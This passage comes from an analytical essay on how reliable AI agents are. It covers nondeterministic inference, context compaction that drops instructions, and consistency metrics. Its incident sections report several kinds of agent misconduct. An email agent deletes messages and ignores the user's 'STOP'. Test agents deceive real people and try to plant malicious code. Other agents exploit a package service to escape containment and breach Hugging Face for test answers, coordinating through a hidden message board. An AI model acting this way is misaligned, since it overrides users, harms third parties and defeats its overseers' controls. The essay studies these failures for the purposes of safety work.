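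Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often this happens in five open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On mathematics and programming problems, they compared each model's output in batches of various sizes with a reference run that used a fixed order of addition. Where the two runs had agreed so far, the next token differed in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. For four of the five models, the two competing tokens were always among the top three. These rates are low per token, but an answer may contain hundreds of tokens.

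### What repeatable inference costs

Thinking Machines removed the differences with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. These kernels are slower because a fixed order is inefficient for some batches. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement.

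Requiring repeatable output for one request can also slow down others that don't need it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven requests on a server that produced 931 tokens a second in its normal mode. When one of the eleven required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415 tokens a second.

Their own method lets the server produce a few tokens at full speed and then checks them. A verifier, which is the same model running on a block of fixed size, recomputes the tokens together. Because the block always has the same shape, its additions happen in the same order each time. If the server has produced three tokens and the verifier agrees with the first but not the second, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the verifier's token, discards the third and continues from there. It also overwrites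 the internal values stored for those tokens, since they could carry the old rounding forward. Users receive only tokens that have passed this check. With one deterministic request among eleven, the server produced 911 tokens a second. Even when every request required determinism, it had to recompute at most 11% of tokens across eight workloads.

Chu and colleagues reduce the checking further by running the verifier only when the top two scores are close. Two of their models gave fully repeatable output with checks on 15% and 19% of steps. A third model, trained to reason at length, had so many near-ties that it needed checks on half of its steps.

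Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the batch's shape fixed instead. Most standard kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch's shape doesn't change. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then pads every later batch with dummy entries to a size of 256. On a busy server, its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels. On a quiet server, most of the computation goes to dummy entries, and with a single active request CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels when batches were padded to more than 64 entries.

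Zhao and colleagues prove that a request's output doesn't depend on the requests processed alongside it, its position or its time of arrival. The proof assumes the same weights, settings, hardware and software, and the same division of the model across GPUs. A provider can therefore change a model's outputs by moving it to newer chips, even if the model itself stays the same.

### Different text around the same request

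All of these methods assume that the model receives the same context twice, but a deployed agent seldom does. As the experiments on approval decisions showed, the decision in a close case can depend on the other cases in the context or on whether a claim comes in a separate message. Rewording the request can also change the result.

Customers seldom supply everything at once. One may write that her kettle is broken, then that it arrived that way, and give the order number only in a third message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (May 2025) simulates such exchanges by splitting complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces and revealing at most one piece per turn. Average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces, partly because the models were less capable and partly because they were less reliable. Models that made a mistake during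 a conversation tended not to recover. The gap may be different for current models.

The position and amount of material in the context also matter. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models underuse information in the middle of a long context. Those findings also suggest performance declines as the input grows, even when the relevant information is present.

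Stored memory makes two runs differ even if the customer types the same words, because notes from earlier tickets are added to the context before the request. The engineer who resubmits the kettle ticket may see a simpler version of this. The first run's refund is now in the order record, and an agent that reads the record should refuse a second refund.

### The deleted emails

In compaction, a harness replaces a long history with a summary. In most harnesses, the model writes this summary. Compaction usually starts when the context window is 90% to 95% full, according to Salle and colleagues.

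In February 2026 this step went wrong for Summer Yue, who directs superintelligence alignment and safety research at Meta (Ahmed, 2026). In posts that Willison reproduced on his weblog, she says she asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction at that point.

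The agent began deleting emails. A screenshot shows it running a command, under the comment "Nuclear option", to bin everything older than 15 February that it hadn't marked to keep. Yue asked what was going on, told it to stop, and three minutes after her first question typed "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer hosting it and kill its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

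No attacker took part, and the harness had summarised the history as its developers intended. But compaction may not be the whole explanation. Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she wrote that she might have missed one. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going when she told it to stop. Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote that it had saved a rule in memory to show its plan and get approval before acting. Such a rule changes the context of later runs, but it works only if the model follows it.

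*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent had an inbox, tools to list, read and delete emails, and an instruction to suggest deletions but wait for approval. After 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised the history, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed. The experiment ran 100 sessions, using 20 random seeds with each of five versions of that message. The agent deleted emails in none of the sessions before the summary and in 30 of them afterwards.

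The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). When the summary included the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 2 of 25 sessions (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The loss of the instruction therefore explains much of the behaviour, but this model sometimes deleted emails even when the instruction was in its context.

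### Which instructions a summary loses

*Governance Decay* (2026) found a similar pattern in seven models. None of them broke the stated policy while its full text was in the context, but after the context was summarized once, they broke it in 30% of episodes. In a more controlled test of the cause, the researchers gave a GLM model a summary that left out the policy, and it broke the policy 60% of the time. When they put the policy back into the same summary, the violations stopped.

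Violations of policies specific to an organisation rose by 50 percentage points, compared with six points for safety norms that the models had already learned in training. A model is unlikely to have learned in training that a particular shop requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above £200, so it probably won't know the rule if the summary omits it.

Salle and colleagues studied long software tasks with larger models. In one of their benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program and may not copy the original, use the internet or wrap the old version. These three rules appear once, in the first message. The summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules out of three, and the tenth omitted an average of 1.93. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a rule that has dropped out rarely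 returns.

The agents' scores barely showed this. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can take in about a million tokens, showed no measurable difference in score whether the harness summarised early and often or late and seldom. Salle and colleagues suggest that summarising does little harm on such benchmarks because the agent's work is in files that it can reread afterwards. A rule against copying isn't in a file, so the agent can't recover it that way. Some of their agents did break the rules, but they began before the first summary, so losing rules in a summary can't have been the initial cause.

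Some instructions are more likely than others to be lost when a session is summarised. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a summary in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries preserved 81% of them. They lost only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. A similar summary for the refund agent would record the £54 owed for the kettle but omit that a supervisor has to approve the refund. The researchers didn't track how these losses affected the users' projects.

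In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, which used mostly smaller open-weight models, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Most of the models kept an instruction more often when it came near the end of the history. In one set of agent histories, retention was around 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. Marking an instruction as an important constraint raised retention from 24% to 38% with one summariser.

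Wang and colleagues obtained a much larger improvement by keeping the instructions out of the summary. A small second model reads each user message and copies any lasting constraint into a separate list, which the harness attaches to every summary. The list retained over 90% of the constraints. On test questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The method can still fail if the second model misses a constraint or the agent's own model fails to follow one on the list.

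### Changes to the model, tools and data

The engineer may have repeated the request a month later, after the system had changed. A model update changes the probabilities of the outputs for the same context. Different tools or data change the context that the same request produces. Both can happen without the retailer editing its own instructions.

Salle and colleagues' comparison of models suggests that an update can make a harmless setting in the harness harmful, even if it makes the agent better overall. When they removed the model's earlier reasoning from the history before each summary, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same on a benchmark of reproducing research papers, while GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43. A team that found this setting harmless with the older model and kept it after moving to GPT-5.4 would lose over a quarter of the newer model's score. The newer model's summaries also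 omitted fewer of the three rules, 1.76 on average against 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

A tool's developers may make a change they regard as minor, such as having the order lookup report prices in pence instead of pounds. The record for the kettle would then read 5400, and the agent might request a refund of £5,400. A refund function that rejects amounts above the order total would stop this, but only if the function itself reads the price correctly.

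Yue's case shows how a change of data can change an agent's actions. Her instruction had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but when she used the same instruction on a larger inbox, the extra emails triggered a step that the test inbox had never needed.

Some of this variation is avoidable. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) recommends recording the prompt, model version, sampling settings and, where relevant, tool configuration and permissions before a run starts, and keeping them fixed until it ends. A retailer can do this for a single ticket, but it can't keep its order database from changing over a month.

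### How a small difference grows

Every token that a model produces becomes part of the input for the next one, so changing one token can change everything after it. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B, first alone and then on a busy server, and compared the outputs token by token. The two versions often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, the next stretch of agreement was close to zero tokens long in most requests. Chu and colleagues tracked the values that a model stores for earlier tokens and found that rounding error stayed low and steady until the first different token, where it jumped by a factor of 12 or more, so the error doesn't seem to build up beforehand.

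Much of this divergence is harmless. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" both answer a question about Feynman's birthplace. Mandl and colleagues propose treating two results as equivalent if they match on the properties that later steps use. Two runs that refund £54 to the original card would then be equivalent even if the apologies differ. For results that are not equivalent, Mandl and colleagues put a fixed check where the variable part of the process ends, an arrangement they call a Deterministic Envelope.

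In an agent, however, a harmless-looking word can change what happens next, because the harness passes it to a tool. Suppose the model is writing a search of the refund policy and gives "cracked" and "faulty" almost the same probability. If it picks "cracked", the search returns the page on goods damaged in transit, and the agent pays the refund. If it picks "faulty", the search returns the page on manufacturers' warranties, and the agent tells the customer to contact the maker. The harness adds the returned page to the context, so in the second case the model reads about warranties at every later step. The choice of word may have come from a rounding error, a random draw or a phrase in the ticket, but the effect after the search is the same.

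Runs that diverge can also reach the same state again. An agent that searches the policy before looking up the order may end up with the same facts as one that looks up the order first. The difference becomes hard to undo once an action has changed stored data, because a refund sent in error stays in the records that every later run will read.

### What repeatability leaves unsolved

If the model were perfectly repeatable, the engineer could replay the bad refund from a recording of its context, change one item at a time and see which change makes the agent refuse. After Yue's emails were deleted, an engineer could have checked whether the summary omitted the instruction and whether restoring it prevented the first deletion. Gond and colleagues also mention integration tests and audits as uses for deterministic output. These uses can justify some loss of speed, particularly if the server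 applies the slower method only to the requests that need it.

The agent would be no more controllable as a result. The condition for controllability set a minimum for P(τ ∈ A | x), the probability of an acceptable trajectory, in every case *x*. If the model is perfectly repeatable and *x* fixes everything else, each case leads to exactly one trajectory, so

P(τ ∈ A | x) = 0 or 1

Repeatability doesn't determine how many cases get a one. An agent that refunds every ticket is perfectly repeatable, even though some of those refunds may be wrong. Another agent may vary its wording and the order of its lookups and still meet the condition, because every trajectory it might take is acceptable.

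The retailer also needs the agent to behave well on tickets it has never processed. The next customer with a cracked kettle will have a different name and order number and will describe the crack differently, and the agent may have different notes in its memory. These differences change the model's scores, probably by more than rounding does. Deterministic inference would guarantee the same decision only if the context were identical to the first customer's, which almost never happens in a working shop.

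## How much do agents vary between runs, and does it matter?

Suppose the retailer tests two refund agents, and each handles 80% of tickets correctly. Agent A always succeeds on the same 80% and always fails on the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every ticket. If the retailer runs each ticket once, the two agents get about the same score. If it runs each ticket five times, Agent A's result on a given ticket never changes, while Agent B's often does.

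| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tickets solved at least once in five runs (pass@5) | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Tickets solved five times out of five (pass^5) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency (1 if runs always agree, 0 if they split evenly) | 1 | 0.36 |

Researchers who test code generation use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. For a task with success probability *p*,

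pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A programmer with a good test suite can generate five patches and keep one that works, so pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a fair measure of what she gets. A retailer whose agent issues refunds can't run it five times on each request and keep the best result, so it should care more about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

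We estimate pass^k from *n* runs with *c* successes by dividing the number of groups of *k* runs that contain only successes by the total number of groups of *k* runs. If an agent solves a ticket in eight runs out of ten, 56 of the 252 groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.22. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this method is valid only if earlier runs leave nothing behind that could affect later ones, such as a refund in the order record.

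### Where current models fall

Real agents lie between A and B. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 simulated business tasks 20 times each. The tasks included refunds, insurance claims and requests for IT access. A run passed only if it left the right data in the company's systems and changed nothing else. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Share of successes that came from those tasks |
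|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of solving each task, it would solve only about 0.03% of them in all 20 runs. It is therefore much closer to agent A. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to agent B. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, and 78% of its failures were on tasks that it solved in another run.

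Models also differ more in how reliably they solve tasks than in whether they can solve them at all. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involve calling simulated web services. The gap between the best and worst models was seven percentage points in the share of tasks solved at least once, and 44 points in the share solved in all five runs.

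Some of this variation comes from differences in the agents' input, not from non-determinism in the strict sense. A language model plays the customer in Li, Ko and colleagues' tests, as it does in τ-bench, so the customer's messages may differ between runs of the same task.

An average can be steady even if individual results are not. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated its whole benchmark three times with two models, and the average success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 points for one and 0.7 for the other. But agent B, tested once on each of 500 tickets, would have a standard deviation of just 1.8 points, even though chance decides its result on every ticket. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs on a benchmark of real software bugs. A model's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was counted, and some variation remained at temperature zero.

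### The Princeton measurements

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the broadest study of this variation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, which has 165 questions that require browsing, reading files and running code. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. They kept 26 of its tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, at a temperature of zero wherever the provider allowed it.

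Their outcome consistency compares success rates across repeated runs. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task *t*, and there are *T* tasks,

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all have the same result. The range of 30% to 75% in the team's blog post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, comes from that version. The project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, uses the corrected formula and shows scores from 0.55 to 0.87.

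Even these scores are somewhat too high, because five runs can agree by chance. Agent B's true value is 0.36, but its score would average 0.49 over many tickets with five runs each. If *c* is the true value and *K* is the number of runs, the expected score is c + (1 − c)/K. Correcting for this bias lowers the dashboard's range to about 0.44 to 0.84.

An agent can also score high on consistency by failing reliably. The agent with the lowest accuracy on the dashboard, 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents.

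Two more formulas compare the paths that agents take. Both are averages over every pair of runs of the same task:

C_mix = 1 − average JSD(pᵢ, pⱼ)

C_order = 1 − average [edit distance(aᵢ, aⱼ) / length of the longer run]

Here pᵢ is the share of each type of action in run *i*, and JSD (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much two such sets of shares differ. The sequence of actions in run *i* is aᵢ, and the edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose one refund run looks up the order, searches the policy and pays, while another searches the policy, looks up the order and pays. Both runs have the same share of each action, so they score 1 for shares. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements out of three actions, so they score 0.33 for sequence.

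All 15 agents scored higher for consistency in their mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order of those actions (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents choose similar actions but vary in when they take them. This is probably right, but the gap between the scores exaggerates the difference. If the second run had kept the original order but searched the policy twice, it would have scored about 0.98 for mix and 0.75 for order. Some of the gap may therefore come from repeated calls rather than changes in order.

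### Reworded requests and failing tools

The same study measured how rewording a request affects accuracy. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The score is accuracy on these versions divided by accuracy on the original, capped at 1. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 on the dashboard.

The drops were larger on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline's tools leave only a few valid actions, which limits the effect of a misreading, whereas on the open web a slightly different reading can lead to a very different search. Faulty paraphrases may explain a few of the drops. One original question is about the population of a capital city according to the "most recent" census. A sample paraphrase changes this to "recent" census data, which is a different request, and names Paris,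 which saves the agent some work.

Agents did better when tools failed. The researchers simulated timeouts, server errors and similar faults, and eight of the 15 agents lost no accuracy at all. However, this was a mild test. A fault occurred in 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the software around the tool then makes up to three attempts to recover, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three fail:

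0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

If the real code worked this way, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent, and the agent received no errors in four out of five runs with ten calls.

Li, Ko and colleagues found that newer models have trouble with a different kind of tool error. A timeout usually goes away if the agent tries again, but if the refund tool rejects a call because nobody has verified the customer, the agent has to change its plan. On average, the main problem in 80% of failed runs was that the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. For Opus 5, the figure was 96%. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the call had worked.

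The clearest improvement in the Princeton study was that agents broke fewer rules. GPT-4o checked the records of the airline runs for violations such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. The most recent models committed far fewer. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, the share of tasks without a violation ranges from 67% to 99%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Because a model made these judgements, they contain errors, but they come closer to counting control failures than accuracy does.

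### Does enough capability make an agent reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, resistance to faults and rewording, and the quality of an agent's confidence estimates into one reliability score. They report that over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily but the reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. According to Princeton's dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. These two are among the newest models on the dashboard, which has no results for Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

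The improvement in reliability looks small partly because of how reliability is scored. The 15 agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. Resistance to faults and rewording makes up a third of the reliability score, and every agent already scores at least 0.84 on it, so that part could not rise much.

One objection is that reliability needs no separate attention, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. The argument has some force even when the success rate is well below 100%. If an agent's average success rate is *p*, its true outcome consistency is at least (2p − 1)², which is 0.36 at a success rate of 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. On the dashboard, the four most accurate agents also have the four highest outcome consistency scores.

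This is somewhat at odds with the team's finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. That may explain differences in path and cost, but a small model can also be consistent because it fails the same tasks every time.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and that two imperfect agents with the same average accuracy can differ as much as A and B. In their blog post, they estimate that for high-stakes unattended work, reliability matters separately from accuracy until the success rate reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. They guess that each tenfold cut in failures will be as hard as the last. For a retailer that pays 1,000 refunds a day, a success rate of 99% means ten mistakes a day, while 99.99% means one every ten days. If each mistake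 costs £54, the retailer might accept ten a day rather than work to prevent them.

Below that level, agent A is easier to control. Suppose the retailer wants at least a 95% chance of acceptable behaviour in every case. It can exclude the tickets that A always gets wrong from the operating domain, and A then meets the condition on all the others. No choice of tickets would make B meet it. This assumes the retailer can recognise A's bad tickets in advance, and agents' own confidence ratings are little help with that. After every task, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was, then calculated how often a successful run had a higher rating than a failed one. The results ranged from 54% to 75%, where guessing would give 50%. The retailer would have to find the bad tickets through repeated tests.

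Agent A's consistency does make its wrong refunds easier to exploit, as with the phrase that always produces an improper refund.

### Which differences in path matter?

Many differences between runs are harmless, such as the order in which an agent looks things up before issuing a refund. Variety can also be useful. An agent may get around an obstacle by trying another route, and a tool for generating ideas would be useless if it always produced the same ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest leaving path consistency out of the score where variety is welcome.

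In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tried to separate harmful from harmless variation. Six models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, each ran 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. Yagubyan compared tool sequences using the same edit distance as the Princeton team, and scored the arguments of two calls by dividing the number of name–value pairs they shared by the number of distinct pairs in both. For example, two refund calls with the same order number and card but amounts of £54 and £540 share two of four distinct pairs, so they score 0.5.

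Average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. When Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task at the median sequence similarity, 90.2% of runs were correct in the more similar half and 61.2% in the less similar half. Argument similarity had no significant relation to success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

Neither result shows which variation a retailer should worry about. The marking scheme required certain tools, so a run that skipped one was both less similar to the others and wrong by definition. Vague requests probably lowered both measures too. On tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", sequence similarity fell to 0.79 and argument similarity to 0.52. The argument score also treats all differences alike, so a reworded apology counts as much as a wrong amount. In the Princeton study,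 the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and the agent enters that amount as an argument. An agent that followed the usual three steps but entered £540 for a £54 kettle would still get a perfect score for sequence similarity.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences in path began in the first two steps, and proposed checking just those two calls against a reference run. But the runs averaged only 1.9 tool calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones, which left little room for later differences. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* offers better evidence about long runs. In its software tasks, paths often separated within the first few per cent of the tokens and then developed into different strategies.

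The study has other limits. It has one author, and each category contained only three or four tasks. The ten tools were simulated and always gave the same reply to the same input, and every run used a temperature of 1.

A more promising approach is to measure contradictions and ignore differences in wording. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) estimates at each turn how much two future runs from the same point would contradict each other. In tests with Qwen models, using this estimate reduced variation in seven of eight settings and improved progress on the task in all eight.

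### Errors over many steps

People often argue that long tasks must be unreliable because small errors multiply. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the run, a run of *N* steps succeeds with probability

P(success) = pᴺ

With 99% success per step, that gives 82% for 20 steps, just under half for 69 and 37% for 100.

The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly, which they usually aren't. If an agent averages one error per 100-step run and the errors are independent, 37% of runs have none. If instead one run in five contains five errors and the rest contain none, 80% of runs succeed with the same error rate per step. This second pattern is plausible for agents, because one wrong policy page in the context can mislead the agent at every later step. An agent may also notice and correct an error, in which case the error doesn't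 ruin the run.

Wan and colleagues compared the calculation with real results. Their models passed 93% of single tasks and 74% of chains of 20 linked tasks, excluding chains that no model ever passed (61% with those included). The observed rate for long chains was 33 points higher than the product of the rates for their separate tasks. However, an agent could pass a chain without completing all 20 tasks, because the grader checked only the final result and the earlier results it depended on. Half of the successful runs used 14 calls or fewer. The product is therefore a poor forecast for these chains, but we can't infer from the gap how far errors in a fully dependent process are independent.

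*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than an established law. It suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. For a retailer, this would mean fewer failed tickets than the multiplication predicts, but more damage from each.

Longer tasks seem to vary more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports the most variation on tasks that span several applications. *ARIA* (Azevedo, Lima and Faria, 2026) describes an agent that tests a car's touchscreen system. The agent ran six test scenarios five times each, and 25 of the 30 runs gave the most common result for their scenario. The two shortest scenarios gave the same result every time. The longest, switching on a Wi-Fi access point, took an average of 80 model calls and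 produced one pass, two bug reports and two runs that ended without a verdict. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the agent found the same real fault in the language menu in all five runs of the next longest scenario, at 67 calls.

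## What do incidents show about agents that exceed their task?

An agent run that goes badly off course counts as one failed task in a benchmark, but outside a benchmark it can also affect people unconnected to the task. This happened in July 2026 during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies what advanced models can do. For this incident and three others, we ask whether there was a flaw to patch, whether the agent had more authority than its task needed, and what the operator changed afterwards.

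### A test with open internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the models' full capabilities.

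In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet, in some cases against real people. AISI counted 19 such actions, most of them part of one sustained effort by an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. It also sent messages to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI tools. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduced, suggests that the agent chose the project because it mistakenly believed the project was connected to the challenge.

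A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. The agents reached the internet through a setting that AISI's staff had chosen, so there was no flaw in the isolation to patch. The agents had far more authority than the task required. They needed to download tools, but they could also open accounts and write to strangers on any site that allowed it.

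AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic from a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They could interrupt the agents easily, but they didn't know they needed to until the alert because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

### Why most runs looked normal

AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine of the ten runs. The last column below gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with each result, assuming the runs were independent.

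| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than these intervals indicate.

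Even with Mythos 5, 34 of 43 runs stayed within the test. The most likely explanation is that the model is unlikely to deceive a stranger at almost any point in a run, and is usually more likely to try the intended route again. An agent turns to deception only if likelier steps keep failing, and perhaps only if it also finds something suggestive online. Once it has done so, its context contains the plan, the invented identities and the replies, which all make further deception more likely. This would also explain why the 19 actions formed a few connected efforts and weren't scattered evenly across the runs.

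In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that overstep their limits, but this can't be the whole cause, because some agents behaved the same way even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also names the agents' persistence and open internet access as factors. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people, an instruction that hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models.

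AISI warns that it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere. Its evidence is also mixed on whether the agents recognised that their targets were real. The project's maintainer would have received the same messages whether or not the agent knew it was writing to a real person. But if it took the maintainer for a character in the simulation, it misjudged where the test ended, and training it to be honest with real people might not have helped.

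Afterwards AISI began adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges. All its other evaluations already had them. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. All of these measures are outside the model. Willison found the agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had switched off the classifiers and left the network open.

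### Patched flaws and new ones

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production systems. It did not yet know who was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the attackers as its own models, which it had been testing internally on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software.

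OpenAI had not given these agents direct internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

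This time there were many flaws to patch. Willison notes that Artifactory's release notes list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses the agents had used to get in and replaced the affected credentials.

OpenAI had already patched Artifactory once, just before the attack. Agents had gained administrator control of the service on 26 June, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it failed. Over two days, staff blocked the vulnerable routes and removed a shared credential from new workloads, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. The patches had closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but the agents still had the same unsolved tasks, a lot of computing time, and access to a service connected to the internet.

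The agents also communicated through Artifactory, and at first they did not need to exploit a flaw to do so. In May one agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. The shared credential OpenAI had given the agents for fetching packages also let them write files. Over the following weeks the notes became a message board where agents shared discoveries. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

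OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this activity to tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded this. Many agents already had the required answer but carried on for days because they had read online that the grader also checked how they obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

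The agents responded differently to the message board. One wrote in its reasoning that its task didn't cover Hugging Face's real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part. The agent that continued violated what Siu and colleagues call source authorization, because another test agent had no power to approve anything. The effect resembled prompt injection, except that no outsider had planted the instruction.

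### What the usual safeguards might have changed

OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the harness and system prompt from ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that the text and code around a model affect how it behaves, but OpenAI's summary doesn't include the remaining rate. If a hundredfold drop started from 20%, one run in 500 would still compromise infrastructure, which matters to a company that runs thousands of agents.

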